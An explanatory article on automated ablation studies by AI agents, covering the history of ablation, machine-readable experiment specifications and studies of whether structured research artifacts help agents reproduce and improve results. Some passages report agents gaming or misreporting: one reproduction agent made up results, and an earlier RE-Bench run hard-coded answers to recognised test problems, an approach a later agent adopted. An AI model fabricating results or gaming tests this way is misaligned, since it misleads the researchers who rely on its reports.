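# Automated ablation studies by AI agents

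## What an ablation study is and what automating one involves

An ablation study removes or changes one part of a method and measures the effect on the result. Machine learning researchers use such studies to find out which parts of a method contribute to its performance. A new image classifier may differ from its predecessor in architecture, training data and training schedule all at once, so researchers can't tell from the overall score which difference mattered. To find out, someone has to write a slightly different version of the program for each part under test, run each version and compare the scores. AI systems that write and run code can now do much of this labour. Researchers have begun to test how reliably they do it and whether a precise, machine-readable description of the original experiment helps them.

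### One layer removed

*Utilizing Large Language Models for Ablation Studies* (Sheikholeslami, Ghasemirahni and colleagues, 2025) gives a very small example. Its program trains a neural network to sort images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel images, into ten classes. Each image passes through three convolutional layers, which pick out local patterns, and then two fully connected layers, which use those patterns to classify the image. The researchers wanted to know how much the second convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer each contribute.

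The complete network is the *baseline*, to which the other versions are compared. Each layer is a *component*, a part that can be removed or changed separately. A component can also be a term in the loss function (the quantity that training reduces), a rule for filtering the data, or a single column of a data table. A *variant* is a version of the experiment that differs from the baseline in one or more stated ways, such as the network without its second convolutional layer. The *evaluator* is the fixed program that scores every version, here by counting the images the network labels correctly. The *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. The same network gets slightly different scores with different seeds, so a small gap between baseline and variant may be noise. Runs with the same seed can also differ in their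 data and software environment (AI Engineer, *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, undated online guide).

If the full method M scores S(M) and the method without component c scores S(M − c), the ablation measures the difference, S(M) − S(M − c). For example, if the full classifier labelled 75% of the images correctly and the reduced one 71% (invented figures), the layer's *marginal effect* would be four percentage points. A marginal effect is the change in score from adding a component to a stated set of other components. The same layer might add nothing in a different network, because one component's effect can depend on which others are present.

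Even in so small a network, "remove the second layer" is an incomplete instruction. The second layer turns 32 channels of data into 64, and the third layer takes 64 as input. Deleting only the second layer therefore crashes the program, as happened with the first code that Sheikholeslami and colleagues got from a language model. Changing the third layer to accept 32 channels fixes the crash, but it also halves that layer's weights, from 73,728 to 36,864. The layer sizes also imply that the network halves the image's width and height after each convolution. If the halving after the second layer stays, the variant has about 1.09 million weights, compared with the baseline's 1.15 million. If it is removed along with the layer, the first fully connected layer receives four times as many inputs, and the "reduced" network grows to about 4.2 million weights. Both programs run, and a results table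 could label either one "second layer removed", but they test different things. A reader needs the code or a written statement of exactly what was meant to change to tell them apart.

### Where the term comes from

The term "ablation" is an analogy with biology. Neuroscientists damage a region of an animal's brain in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, used this tradition as the model for their experiments on networks. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, credit Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, with bringing the term into the study of technical systems. Newell used it in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding, published in 1975. Speech systems of that period, such as the one that Reddy, Erman and colleagues (1973) described in *The Hearsay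 Speech Understanding System*, combined separate modules of knowledge about sounds, grammar and the subject under discussion. Engineers had designed each module but could not say how much it contributed to the whole system, so Newell proposed removing one and observing the effect.

Ablation requires a system that still works, though less well, after a part is removed. Many AI programs of the 1980s stopped working entirely, so their builders had to replace a sophisticated part with a simpler one. Replacement remains common. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 published papers, and 59% of the ablations modified a component while 41% removed one.

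Researchers can remove part of a neural network before or after training, a choice that Newell's speech systems did not present. In most machine-learning papers, researchers remove the part first and train the reduced network from scratch. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a trained model, leave the weights unchanged and replace the model's internal signals while it runs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists zeros, averages, random noise and values from a different input as the usual replacements. Other researchers set some of the trained weights to zero.

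Removing a part before training can give a different result from removing it afterwards. DETR is a network that finds and labels objects in photographs. Its designers reported that removing every block of the encoder, its first stage, before training lowered average precision by 3.9 points. The drop was larger, 8.2 points, when they took predictions from the first block of the decoder, its second stage, instead of the last. From these results, Hütten and colleagues expected the encoder to be the least sensitive of the main parts. They then took a trained DETR and zeroed half the weights in the matrices that feed the encoder's attention layers, repeating this with 100 random selections. The score for placing boxes around objects fell by 39 points, the largest loss of any part they tested. The two studies' scores use different scales, so the sizes of the drops are not directly comparable, but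 the ranking of the parts did change. A plausible reason is that a network can adapt to a missing part during training but not afterwards.

By the 2010s, too few authors ran ablations. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that papers often proposed many changes at once and reported a gain without isolating its source. Sometimes one change had produced the entire gain, but readers were left thinking that all the changes were necessary. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that peer review was partly to blame, since it rewards technical novelty and a complicated architecture looks more novel than careful tuning. Their main example was language modelling, where several papers had credited their gains to new network designs. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the competing models equally well, a nearly unaltered LSTM, a design from 1997,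 performed best.

*Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (2021) repeated the complaint three years later under the name "bad credit assignment", and asked authors to train baselines and new models under comparable conditions. Reviewers have taken up the point. Abramovich and Chechik found that nearly half of all submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablations. But Hütten and colleagues observe that authors often run ablations to justify a design they have already chosen, and learn little about the network's inner workings.

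### Ablations and their neighbours

Authors use the word "ablation" loosely, and several other experiments look much the same because they also run a program many times with small differences. In a hyperparameter sweep, the researcher varies a setting such as the learning rate (the size of each training step) to find its best value, whereas an ablation measures what a part contributes. Hütten and colleagues found sweeps presented as ablations in several of the best-known computer vision papers, including the DETR paper.

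The boundary is also blurred for a better reason. Suppose researchers carefully tune a new method's learning rate, then remove one component and retrain at the same rate. The reduced version may do worse only because that rate no longer suits it. Retuning every variant would remove the doubt, but it would turn each ablation into a sweep of its own and multiply the compute required. Tuning can have a large effect, and in the LSTM case it accounted for the entire supposed gain.

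In a reproduction, the researcher reruns a published experiment without deliberately changing anything and checks whether the result is compatible with the original. An ablation can be reproduced too. Sheikholeslami and colleagues chose a paper on sorting emergency patients by urgency that described an ablation but didn't include its code in the public repository. They had a language model write the missing code, got mostly similar results, and then compared the code with the original, which the paper's authors sent on request.

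An extension adds a part that the original method lacked. The experiment is close to an ablation in reverse, because comparing the method with and without the new part measures that part's marginal effect. The two differ mostly in purpose, since researchers extend a method in the hope of raising its score but usually expect an ablation to lower it.

### A better score or an explanation of the score

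This difference in purpose matters a great deal when a machine runs the experiments. AI Engineer's guide distinguishes three achievements that are often lumped together as "automated research". Optimisation finds a version that scores higher. An empirical regularity is a relationship that recurs whenever someone looks for it. An explanation gives the reason for that relationship.

Optimisation is the easiest to hand to an agent. The guide's example is "autoresearch", a program by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It measures a baseline, tries a change to the training code, trains for a fixed time, and keeps or discards the change according to the score. This procedure doesn't require knowing why a change helped. Each accepted change beat the version before it, which is some evidence of its effect, but only in combination with the changes accepted up to then. After twenty more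 changes, it may contribute nothing. The loop's only rule is to keep what raises the score, so nothing prompts it to go back and remove that change.

Explaining an improvement requires going back to test what caused it. Suppose that a filter discards some training records and the model improves. The improvement may have come from removing bad records, or from a shift in the balance of topics among the remaining records. Running the same comparison ten more times would confirm the improvement but not show which explanation is right. The guide proposes two other experiments, one that applies the filter while holding the topic balance fixed and one that recreates the new balance without the filter. Either might well yield a worse model than the current one, which would make the run useless for optimisation, but it could still be the most informative run of the series.

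An ordinary ablation falls between these aims. "Without this layer the classifier loses four points" is a regularity if it holds across seeds, and it assigns credit to a part, but it doesn't explain how the layer improves the score. Lipton and Steinhardt complained about missing ablations, but they also called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and noted that examining a model's errors or testing its robustness can also help.

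### The steps, and who takes them

An ablation study breaks down into six pieces of work, each of which a person or a machine might do:

1. Describe the experiment: what the baseline is, which parts may change, what must stay fixed and how the evaluator scores a run.
2. List the possible variants. In another of their tests, on a table of particle-collision data, Sheikholeslami and colleagues asked for six columns to be dropped singly and in pairs, which already makes 21 variants.
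3. Choose which of them to run, because every variant costs at least one round of training.
4. Write the code for each, including knock-on repairs such as the narrower third layer in the image classifier.
5. Run the variants under the same conditions as the baseline.
6. Interpret the scores: decide which differences are real and what they say about the components.

Other authors divide the work into fewer steps. Sheikholeslami and colleagues have three (design, experimentation, and analysis with presentation), and Abramovich and Chechik have two (planning and execution). The finer division is useful because a system can be good at one step and poor at the next. It also shows how much of a supposedly automated study people still did. Sheikholeslami and colleagues built AblationMage around language models and describe it as semi-automatic. In the image-classifier test, a person decided which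 two layers to examine and marked them with comments in the code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, wrote the variants and the plotting code. A person then ran the program, which crashed, and sent the error message back to the model for a correction. So the model did the fourth step and helped with the sixth, while people chose the variants and ran them.

An *agent* is a language model that edits files, runs commands, reads the results and decides its next step. Abramovich and Chechik describe the common design, ReAct, as a cycle in which the model writes out a thought, takes an action such as running a program, receives an observation such as an error message, and begins again. A script, by contrast, works through a list fixed in advance. It can train 500 variants overnight without a language model, and it is cheaper and easier to check when the variants are already known and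 coded. But a script does only what its author foresaw. If a layer raises an error on its input, the script stops or skips to the next item, whereas an agent can read the message, rewrite the layer and continue. An agent can also drop a variant that now looks pointless, or add one that an odd result suggests.

The same freedom lets an agent change the experiment without saying so. If asked to get the classifier running again, it might keep the step that halves the image or delete it, and either repair would clear the error. AI Engineer's guide distinguishes repairs by how they affect the comparison. Fixing a typo restores the intended variant, while changing the data, the training budget or the evaluation method creates a different one, unless the plan allowed for it. An agent can apply this distinction only if someone has written the plan in a form it can read.

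## What a machine-readable experiment description contains

An *experiment specification* is a structured, machine-readable statement of what to run, what may change, what to measure and how to judge the result. It can be anything from a comment in the code to a folder with dozens of files, and the less detail it gives, the more an agent has to guess.

### Comments, configuration files and sweeps

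AblationMage, the tool from the image-classifier test, accepts code comments as a specification. Users type "#ABLATABLE_COMPONENT" beside a line they want to test, or describe the variants in plain English above the relevant code. The marker doesn't specify that the next layer depends on the marked line, which led to the crash. A plain-English description can include more detail. For the emergency-triage network, Sheikholeslami and colleagues described five variants, two of which removed three layers and set the first layer's output size to 8 and 64, respectively.

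A configuration file is a text file of named settings that a program reads when it starts. If one of the settings switches a component on or off, a researcher can turn the component off without editing the code. An ordinary configuration file describes one run, but sweep tools also accept a list of values where the file would normally hold one. *ABLATOR* (Fostiropoulos and Itti, 2023) gives an example for a network that learns from data tables. The example sets a limit of 2,000 trials, names the quantity to minimise, and lists the allowed values of each setting, including `residual: [True, False]` for residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer). According to Ablator's *Ablation experiment* tutorial, the Optuna library then draws trials from these lists, and the Ray library runs them in parallel.

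Such a file doesn't distinguish a component under test from a setting that merely needs tuning, though the tool should choose its trials differently for each. Fostiropoulos and Itti compared five optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training. Random sampling gave each optimiser about a fifth of the trials. A sampler designed to find the best configuration gave 76% of them to one optimiser that had done well early on, and the others then scored worse on average than they had under random sampling. Concentrating trials this way is sensible in a tuning sweep, but it biases an ablation, so an ablation's specification should include the sampling rule.

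Agents can also fill in the files. A team described in Microsoft's *Using Agents to Setup Experiments* (2026) had several configuration files per experiment, each in a slightly different format, and colleagues often got them wrong. The team built an agent that collects the experiment's name, hypothesis, dataset and variants, then writes the files. For example, a request to vary a threshold from 1 to 4 in steps of 0.5 yields seven variants. Microsoft reports a dramatic gain in speed and reliability but gives no figures. Some of the remaining errors occurred because users described their experiment badly or didn't quite know what they wanted, so the agent wrote files for a different experiment. The hypothesis also went into a README file as free text, which a person can read but an ordinary script can do little with.

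### Declaring the removable parts

Frameworks built for ablation give the user an explicit place to list the removable parts. *AutoAblation* (Sheikholeslami, Meister et al., 2021) added one to Maggy, an open-source system that runs machine-learning trials across a cluster of computers. The user puts the model-building and data-loading code into separate functions, then names the parts to test: a layer, a column of the data table, or a module identified by the layers where it begins and ends. A rule called an *ablation policy* turns these names into a list of trials. The only policy *AutoAblation* implemented removes one component per trial, so testing the six columns of a table of Titanic passengers takes seven trials, including the baseline.

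To build a variant, AutoAblation exports the model's structure as text, deletes the named part and rebuilds the model from the rest. Sometimes the underlying software adjusts the neighbouring layers automatically. Otherwise the framework must work out the new sizes, for example by passing random numbers through the shortened network. The paper leaves a general solution to future work, along with cases where removing one layer requires changes elsewhere. Users have to write those variants by hand.

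The Titanic test also shows that a complete declaration does not guarantee a meaningful result. With all six columns, the model predicted survival correctly for 58.3% of the test passengers, averaged over five repeats. Removing any one column raised the score, up to 69.5% without the fare. A poorly trained baseline is a more likely explanation than six harmful columns. In the standard version of this dataset about 62% of passengers died, so predicting death every time would probably have scored higher than the baseline, although the test used a customised version and the exact share may differ. All seven trials ran as declared, but the declaration did not require the baseline to perform well.

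Ablator, the framework that Fostiropoulos and Itti built, keeps every variant in one program and selects among them with switches. They wanted a single code base because even the order in which a program multiplies matrices can affect a score, and separately written variants may differ in many such ways. The switches can take little code. Adding residual connections to an existing model took two lines, and adding a choice of attention masks took nine.

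Ablator also gives each setting a type, and two of these types are useful for ablation. A *Derived* setting has no value in the file because the program calculates it from other settings. For example, the size of a model's input may depend on the dataset. If a programmer made the width of the image classifier's third layer a *Derived* setting, removing the second layer would not cause a crash. A *Stateless* setting, such as a seed or a folder path, can differ between runs of the same experiment. Ablator computes an experiment's identifier from all the remaining settings, so two experiments with the same identifier agree on every setting in the file that their author meant to hold constant.

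### Two precedents from biology

Systems biologists faced a similar problem because their standard formats recorded a model's equations but not the simulations behind a published figure. In *Reproducible computational biology experiments with SED-ML*, Waltemath, Adams and colleagues (2011) presented a format for describing those simulations. A SED-ML file specifies the models, the simulation algorithms, which algorithm to run on which model, how to process the raw numbers, and which plots or tables to produce, but it doesn't contain the results.

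A SED-ML file describes a variant by pointing to the original model and listing the changes, so the model doesn't have to be copied. The changes can alter values or add and remove parts of the model's structure. In one example, a model of a genetic circuit oscillates steadily, and changing one parameter makes the oscillations die away. The format allows any change and relies on the simulation software to reject invalid ones, so a program can't use the file to determine which other variants would make sense.

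Smith, Bergmann and colleagues published a further version of the format in *The simulation experiment description markup language (SED-ML)* (2024). SED-ML files have not always been dependable. BioModels, a public repository of biological models, had them for about half of its curated models, but according to *Verification and reproducible curation of the BioModels repository* (2025), nobody had checked them.

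The other precedent involves ablation in nearly its original, biological sense. Adam, a laboratory robot at Aberystwyth University, experimented on yeast strains that each lacked one gene. It was looking for the genes that encode "orphan" enzymes, which biologists believed were active in yeast but had not traced to any gene. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the design. Adam grew the altered strain and normal yeast, each with and without an added nutrient, and tested whether the nutrient's effect depended on the missing gene. It generated and tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The researchers verified three of the 12 by hand and found support for six more in the literature.

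Adam's software recorded all this as logical statements in a tree ten levels deep. One path runs from the whole investigation through the study of one enzyme, one gene and one nutrient to a single repeat with more than 300 readings. *The Automation of Science* (2009) first reported the results, with over 10,000 such units of research and 6.6 million measurements. Its *Supporting Online Material* includes the records as plain text files. Experiment plans have their own entries. *Modeling biomedical experimental processes with OBI* gives an example with an objective, a hypothesis about a nutrient and a test that grows yeast with and without it.

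The detailed records let the team answer a new question without running new experiments. In *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, King, Liakata and colleagues (2011) searched the records for comparable growth measurements from 20 of the altered strains and from normal yeast, and found that removing a non-essential enzyme generally improved growth. They explain that such records are rare because human scientists have to be persuaded to write everything down, whereas a robot produces the records as a by-product of its work.

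### What papers leave out

In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of an experiment a machine-learning paper contains. They used PaperBench, a benchmark in which experts had broken published papers down into the individual requirements for reproducing them faithfully. A language model compared 8,921 requirements from 23 papers with the text of those papers, and judged 45.4% fully specified, 50.2% partly specified and 4.4% absent. The papers covered requirements for writing code worst, fully specifying only 37.3% of them.

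Missing hyperparameters, such as learning rates, made up 26.2% of the gaps, and vague descriptions made up 21.9%. Missing baseline details, which matter directly for an ablation, made up 10.8%. The model had to cite a passage for each judgement, but its labels could still be wrong, and 64% of them carried a high confidence rating. The count covers only the papers' text. Fifteen of the 23 papers had public code, which would fill some of the gaps.

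Liu and colleagues sorted the 3,050 requirements of five papers in more detail. The largest group, 24.1%, covered which variant to run on which dataset, with which settings and how many seeds. Hyperparameters came third, at 17.2%. One sentence in a paper can describe many runs. One of the five papers, on networks that solve equations from physics, crossed four equations with four network widths, five learning rates and three optimisers, for a total of 240 training runs. That paper supplied 1,273 of the 3,050 requirements, so the percentages depend heavily on it.

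### The Agent-Native Research Artifact

Liu and colleagues propose publishing a folder of linked files, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, and treating the paper as one possible summary of it. In most of their tests, agents did better with the folder than with a paper and its code. A short file at the top lets an agent decide whether the rest is relevant. The folder has four layers below this file.

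The first layer holds the reasoning. Each claim has a status, the result that would refute it, and a link to the experiments that test it. Each planned experiment has a setup, a procedure, metrics and an expected direction, such as "method A outperforms method B". Another file lists the tricks that make the method work, with the reason for each, the range over which it holds and a sensitivity rating of low, medium or high. The rating is meant to express how much performance suffers without the trick, so rating a trick honestly requires an ablation. Liu and colleagues print two of these entries from their own project, both with ratings but no measured difference in score.

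The second layer contains the code. For a new algorithm, this may be only the core modules, and an agent writes the data loading and other surrounding code. For an engineering contribution, such as a system for distributed training, the layer contains the whole repository and an index. Settings files give each hyperparameter's value, the reason for it and the range worth searching, and another file specifies the software versions, hardware and seeds. Including only the core modules saves space, but an agent that writes new surrounding code for every variant would reintroduce the accidental differences that Ablator's single code base is meant to prevent.

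The third layer is a tree of what the researchers tried. Its entries are questions, decisions, experiments, changes of direction and dead ends. Each dead-end entry records the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. In one entry from their own project, Liu and colleagues expected trimming surplus code from the folder to raise agents' accuracy on questions about failed approaches to about 80%, but it stayed at 57.5%. A paper would normally omit this result, so another group might try the same thing.

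For new projects, a program can build the tree from a researcher's conversations with a coding agent, which leave a written record much as Adam's experiments did. For an older paper, a language model has to reconstruct the tree. The model's instructions require at least one dead end per tree and forbid inventing any, although many papers report no failures. They suggest taking dead ends from ablations and rejected alternatives, so some dead ends may never have been serious proposals.

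The fourth layer contains the raw evidence: tables with exact values, training curves and logs. Exact results must not appear in the experiment plans. An agent rerunning an experiment can therefore be given the plan and code without the results, so it can't copy the expected numbers into its report. The same separation lets the artifact serve as a training exercise for agents, with the plan as the task and the results as the answer key. But hiding the evidence folder isn't always enough, because other files can contain results too. In Liu and colleagues' own artifact, the short file at the top includes the paper's abstract, which gives the headline results.

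### A sample specification

The fields that Liu and colleagues describe don't specify which components a program may remove, what it may replace them with, or what else must change. The invented example below adds these fields for an image classifier with three components. These are a filter that discards blurred training images, a side output (an extra classifier attached halfway through the network), and a side loss that penalises the side output's errors during training. `LIST` marks the fields a program needs to list the variants, and `JUDGE` marks those it needs to judge them.

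```yaml
baseline:
  code: train.py, version 4f2a9c1
  held_fixed: {epochs: 30, learning_rate: 0.001}

components:
  blur_filter:
    removable: true                             # LIST
    replacements: [drop_same_number_at_random]  # LIST
    requires: []                                # LIST
  side_output:
    removable: true                             # LIST
    replacements: []                            # LIST
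    requires: []                                # LIST
  side_loss:
    removable: true                             # LIST
    replacements: []                            # LIST
    requires: [side_output]                     # LIST

judgement:
  metric: accuracy on 5,000 validation images   # JUDGE
  seeds: [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]                        # JUDGE
  threshold: 0.5 points, mean over seeds        # JUDGE
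```

A program that changes one component at a time gets four variants from this file: no filter, a random filter, no side loss, and no side output. Removing the side output also removes the side loss, which depends on it. With the baseline and five seeds for each version, that makes 25 runs. If the program tries every combination, the three filter states and the three valid combinations of side output and side loss give nine versions, or 45 runs. Without the `requires` field, it would generate twelve versions, three of which would compute a loss on a missing output.

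Because of this dependency, removing the side output also removes the side loss, so the drop in accuracy reflects the removal of both. To isolate the effect of the side output, the program has to compare this variant with the one that lacks only the side loss. The two should score about the same, since a side output without a loss doesn't influence the rest of the network.

The program uses the metric and the seeds to get a set of scores and a rough idea of their noise. The threshold sets how large a difference counts as an effect, and its value here is arbitrary. Fostiropoulos and Itti point out that no statistical test or threshold for accepting a hypothesis is universal, and that choosing one requires knowledge of the field. Whoever writes the file can at least choose the threshold before seeing the results.

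### What no field captures

The sample file fixes training at 30 epochs, or passes through the data, on the unstated assumption that this gives every variant the same amount of training. If the filter discards 5,000 of 45,000 training images, each pass is 12.5% longer without it, so the "no filter" variant also gets 12.5% more training. The random filter removes this difference, but only an author who had already noticed the problem would think to include it.

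Seeds can mislead in a similar way. Many programs draw all their random numbers from one stream. If the program creates the side output before the later layers, removing the side output shifts the stream, and those layers start with different weights under the same seed. The order of the training data is another hidden condition. *Zephon* (2026), a paper on data loading for large models, argues that the loading must be deterministic too if researchers want to attribute a changed result to the one thing they changed. Running extra seeds to address this is expensive at that scale. The paper estimates that one ablation for a 400-billion-parameter model, run with about a thirtieth of the full training compute, costs roughly $250,000.

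Hardware can also affect which variants finish. In Fostiropoulos and Itti's trials, larger models ran out of memory more often, so the surviving results favoured small ones. Someone could add a field for memory or the number of training steps once the problem is known, but finding the assumptions is harder. Language models that compare a paper with its code detect fewer than 46% of the discrepancies, according to a 2026 study by Baumgärtner and Gurevych that Liu and colleagues cite.

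Adam's records were far more detailed than any of these files, but Adam still reached one wrong conclusion. It predicted that a gene called YIL033C encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and tests with 11 nutrients seemed to confirm this. But the gene is also linked to a protein kinase, a kind of enzyme that helps regulate metabolism, and this could explain the same growth pattern. Sparkes and colleagues explain that Adam's model of yeast did not represent control by kinases, so its hypotheses did not include that explanation. They add that the gene may have both functions.

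## Whether structured descriptions help agents reproduce and extend experiments

Writing a detailed specification is worth the effort only if agents work better with it than with an ordinary paper and its code. Liu and colleagues tested whether their artifact helped agents answer questions about a piece of research, reproduce its experiments, and improve on its results. Agents with the artifact did better on average at the first two tasks and had mixed results on the third. But they also had more information than the comparison group, so the gains can't all be attributed to structure.

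### Answering questions about an experiment

The question test covered the 23 PaperBench papers and seven tasks from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning engineering problems scored by a program. For each paper, the comparison agent received the PDF and any public code repository. The RE-Bench tasks have no published papers, so a language model wrote a paper-style account of each official solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered each of 450 questions in a fresh session, once from these materials and once from the artifact. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the answers, giving half marks for partly correct ones. Some questions were drawn from the original materials and others from the artifact, to avoid favouring either format.

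Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, but the gain varied greatly with the type of question:

| Questions | Number | Paper and code | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers: results and methods | 230 | 89.8% | 96.7% |
| Published papers: configuration details | 115 | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| RE-Bench: results and methods | 70 | 51.4% | 92.1% |
| RE-Bench: failed approaches | 35 | 15.7% | 81.4% |

The top row is the fairest test of structure because the PDF contained the answers. The artifact still helped by 6.9 points there, and the agent used 12% fewer tokens because it could use an index to find the right file. But weighted by the number of questions, that row accounts for only about a sixth of the overall gain. In the other rows, the comparison agent often had no way to find the answer. The paper-style accounts left out much of the technical detail and nearly all the failed attempts, and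 some of the published papers had no public code to search for missing settings.

### Reproducing published results

For the reproduction test, Liu and colleagues chose the 15 PaperBench papers with public code and set ten tasks for each, 150 in all. One agent worked from the artifact alone and the other from the PDF and the repository. Both agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same token budget, and the researchers masked the expected numbers in the instructions. A Claude Opus 4.6 judge checked the work against 1,743 requirements without being told which agent had produced it. Hard tasks counted three times as much as easy ones.

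The agent with the artifact scored 64.4%, compared with 57.4% for the agent without it. The gap was 4.9 points on easy tasks and 8.5 on hard ones, which depend more on settings that papers leave out. The artifact helped a good deal on one reinforcement-learning paper. The comparison agent struggled to run the paper's original software and completed only three training attempts before its budget ran out, while the agent with the artifact rewrote the method in a different framework and trained 17 models.

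The advantage was less consistent than the averages suggest. Liu and colleagues count eight wins for the artifact, five ties and two losses, but in their table of individual papers the artifact is behind on five, three of them by at least five points. On the paper with the largest deficit, the agent had made up results. A simple average of the 15 papers gives 61.6% with the artifact and 56.0% without it. The researchers also report p = 0.028 on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce such lopsided differences. The same test on the tabulated scores gives a p of about 0.12, which is weak evidence for an advantage.

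A bigger problem with the comparison is that each artifact drew partly on the marking scheme. The program that compiled it read the paper, the repository and PaperBench's rubric of expert requirements, which includes many details missing from the paper. The judge's requirements came from the same rubrics, which the comparison agent never saw. An agent with an artifact could have scored higher because the artifact was well organised, because it contained extra facts, or because those facts were the ones the judge would check.

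The rationale for this design is that researchers documenting their own work in this format would know the missing details and could include them. The rubrics stand in for that knowledge. On this reading, the test estimates how much a well-documented project helps an agent, rather than the benefit of converting an existing paper, because the compiler can't recover details that its sources lack, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

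### Improving on a result with a record of failures

A list of failed attempts could save an agent a lot of work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published logs of 24,008 agent runs, and the runs that fell short of the reference score used 59.2% of all the tokens. Liu and colleagues turned some of these logs into failure records for five RE-Bench tasks. Two agents started from the official solution to each task and tried to beat its score within eight hours and $50. Both had the solution's code and a description of it, and one also had the failure records.

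The agent with the records made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. The difference was largest on a task that involved getting GPT-3.5, an older language model, to solve 165 programming problems in Rust. The records included an earlier run that had returned hand-written solutions to problems it recognised, bypassing GPT-3.5. That run had scored below the reference, but a note in the artifact described the approach as more promising than further work on prompts. The agent with the records adopted it within ten minutes and had solved 78 problems after four and a half hours. The other agent spent more than six hours mostly adjusting prompts, then found the same approach and finished with 68. The records helped only with optimising the score on this task, because writing answers to individual test problems does not improve the method for generating answers.

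Records also prevented repeated mistakes. In another task, the agent had to restore the performance of a language model after the 50,257 rows of its embedding table, which holds the model's representation of each token, had been scrambled. After 19 minutes, the agent without records tried to work out the original order, and it gave up when the attempt clearly failed. It tried again more than five hours later. The other agent had records that listed similar approaches as dead ends, and it never tried this one.

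On two of the five tasks, however, the agent with the records finished behind. One of these was to write a fast GPU program that computes a running total over 100 million integers, skipping some of them according to a rule. The agent with the records had its first score after 11 minutes, using a design recommended in the records, while the other took 37 minutes. About ten minutes later, the agent without records noticed that all the test inputs lay between −10 and 9, so each could fit into an 8-bit integer (int8) instead of the usual 32 bits. Switching to int8, together with other changes, cut the data moving through memory from about 2 gigabytes to 0.5, and the agent took the lead after about 75 minutes. The agent with the records had mentioned int8 once in its reasoning but never tried it, and spent the later part of the run debugging the recommended design.

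The other loss was on a task to train a language model without several standard operations. The agent without the records chose one architecture early and tuned it for the full eight hours. The agent with the records built and trained one alternative after another from the list, but none beat the simpler design it already had.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the records helped the agent start quickly but then limited its search. Their fairness rule may have made that limit worse. To stop the agent from copying a winning solution, they removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the reference. The records therefore contained only approaches that hadn't met the agent's goal, and an agent that followed them closely was unlikely to find one that did. An ordinary project's records would also include its successes.

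Liu and colleagues repeated these two tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and weaker model, and this time the agent with the records did better on both. It scored 0.27 on the kernel task, compared with 0.64 without the records, and 0.73 on the language-model task, compared with 1.03 (lower is better). Neither agent redesigned the kernel. Both only adjusted its settings, and the one with the records used them to find a range that worked. The researchers suggest that records help most when they contain ideas the agent wouldn't have had by itself, and that future versions should note which model produced each entry. The explanation fits all four comparisons, but each was a single pair of runs, so some of the reversal could be noise.

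### Reusing the work of an earlier reproduction

A later study, *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem with the rubrics. In it, Claude Opus 5 worked through a paper's experiments and packaged what it learned for the next agent. The package contains a repaired codebase, instructions and scripts for setting up the software and data, launchers that run each experiment and extract its score, and a guide that explains the choices made along the way. Opus 5 had only the paper, the official code and supporting files such as datasets, and did not see a rubric.

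The researchers sampled papers that had earned a "spotlight" at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and kept 36. Five people then reproduced each result independently, with help from coding agents. The 1,029 results on which their runs agreed with the published score became the test tasks, so the success rates apply to experiments already known to be reproducible. An agent succeeded if its score fell in the interval

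x̄ ± max(2.78 · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|),

where x̄ is the mean of the five reference scores and s is their standard deviation. In other words, the score had to be within about three standard deviations of the mean, or within 1% of it if that was wider. A score that was too good also failed. An auditing program then checked that the agent had really run the experiment.

Four models attempted every task, once with the raw code and once with the package, and the researchers repeated the whole evaluation three times. The package raised average success from 76.4% to 92.6% and helped the weaker models most. Gemini 3.8 Flash gained 23.2 points, while Opus 5 gained 5.5. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 21.6 points to 3.9, apparently because much of it had come from differences in their ability to fill in missing details.

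Some of those details would invalidate an ablation as well as a reproduction. In one paper's released code, the data loader silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. Gemini 3.8 Flash measured a loss of 8.898 with that code and 2.288 with the repaired version, close to the published 2.303. An ablation run with the faulty loader would still have produced a loss for each variant, but comparing it with the baseline would have been meaningless.

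The package could also do harm. In the first of the three evaluations, it turned 813 failures into successes but 136 successes into failures. Some of these losses were due to chance or lack of time, but Wang and colleagues also warn that the construction process may introduce a wrong setting or a faulty repair that later agents inherit. In an ablation study, such a mistake would affect the baseline and every variant, so comparing their scores might not reveal it.

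API spending fell by 19.7% on average, not counting the roughly $140 per paper spent building the packages. At the reported savings, recovering that cost would take 8 to 13 repetitions of the full set of papers with the three Claude models, and about 76 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was already cheap to run.

### Separating structure from information

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation on the package itself, removing one part at a time and testing Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from a random 12 of the papers. They deleted descriptions of the missing part from the remaining files so that the agent couldn't use them to rebuild it. The success rate was 93.0% with the full package. Removing the repaired code lowered it by 5.2 points, the setup instructions by 4.5, the guide by 3.8 and the launchers by 3.1.

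Each part seems to contribute, but their ranking is uncertain. The researchers ran each version only once, and the gap between the most and least damaging removals is about six tasks out of 287. The four losses add up to 16.6 points, less than the full package's 19.1-point lead over the raw code. The totals can differ because each loss measures the effect of removing one part while keeping the others, and the parts can interact. An agent can sometimes make up for a missing part with extra work. In one case without setup instructions, Sonnet 5 rebuilt the software environment itself and still produced measurements for all 58 tasks.

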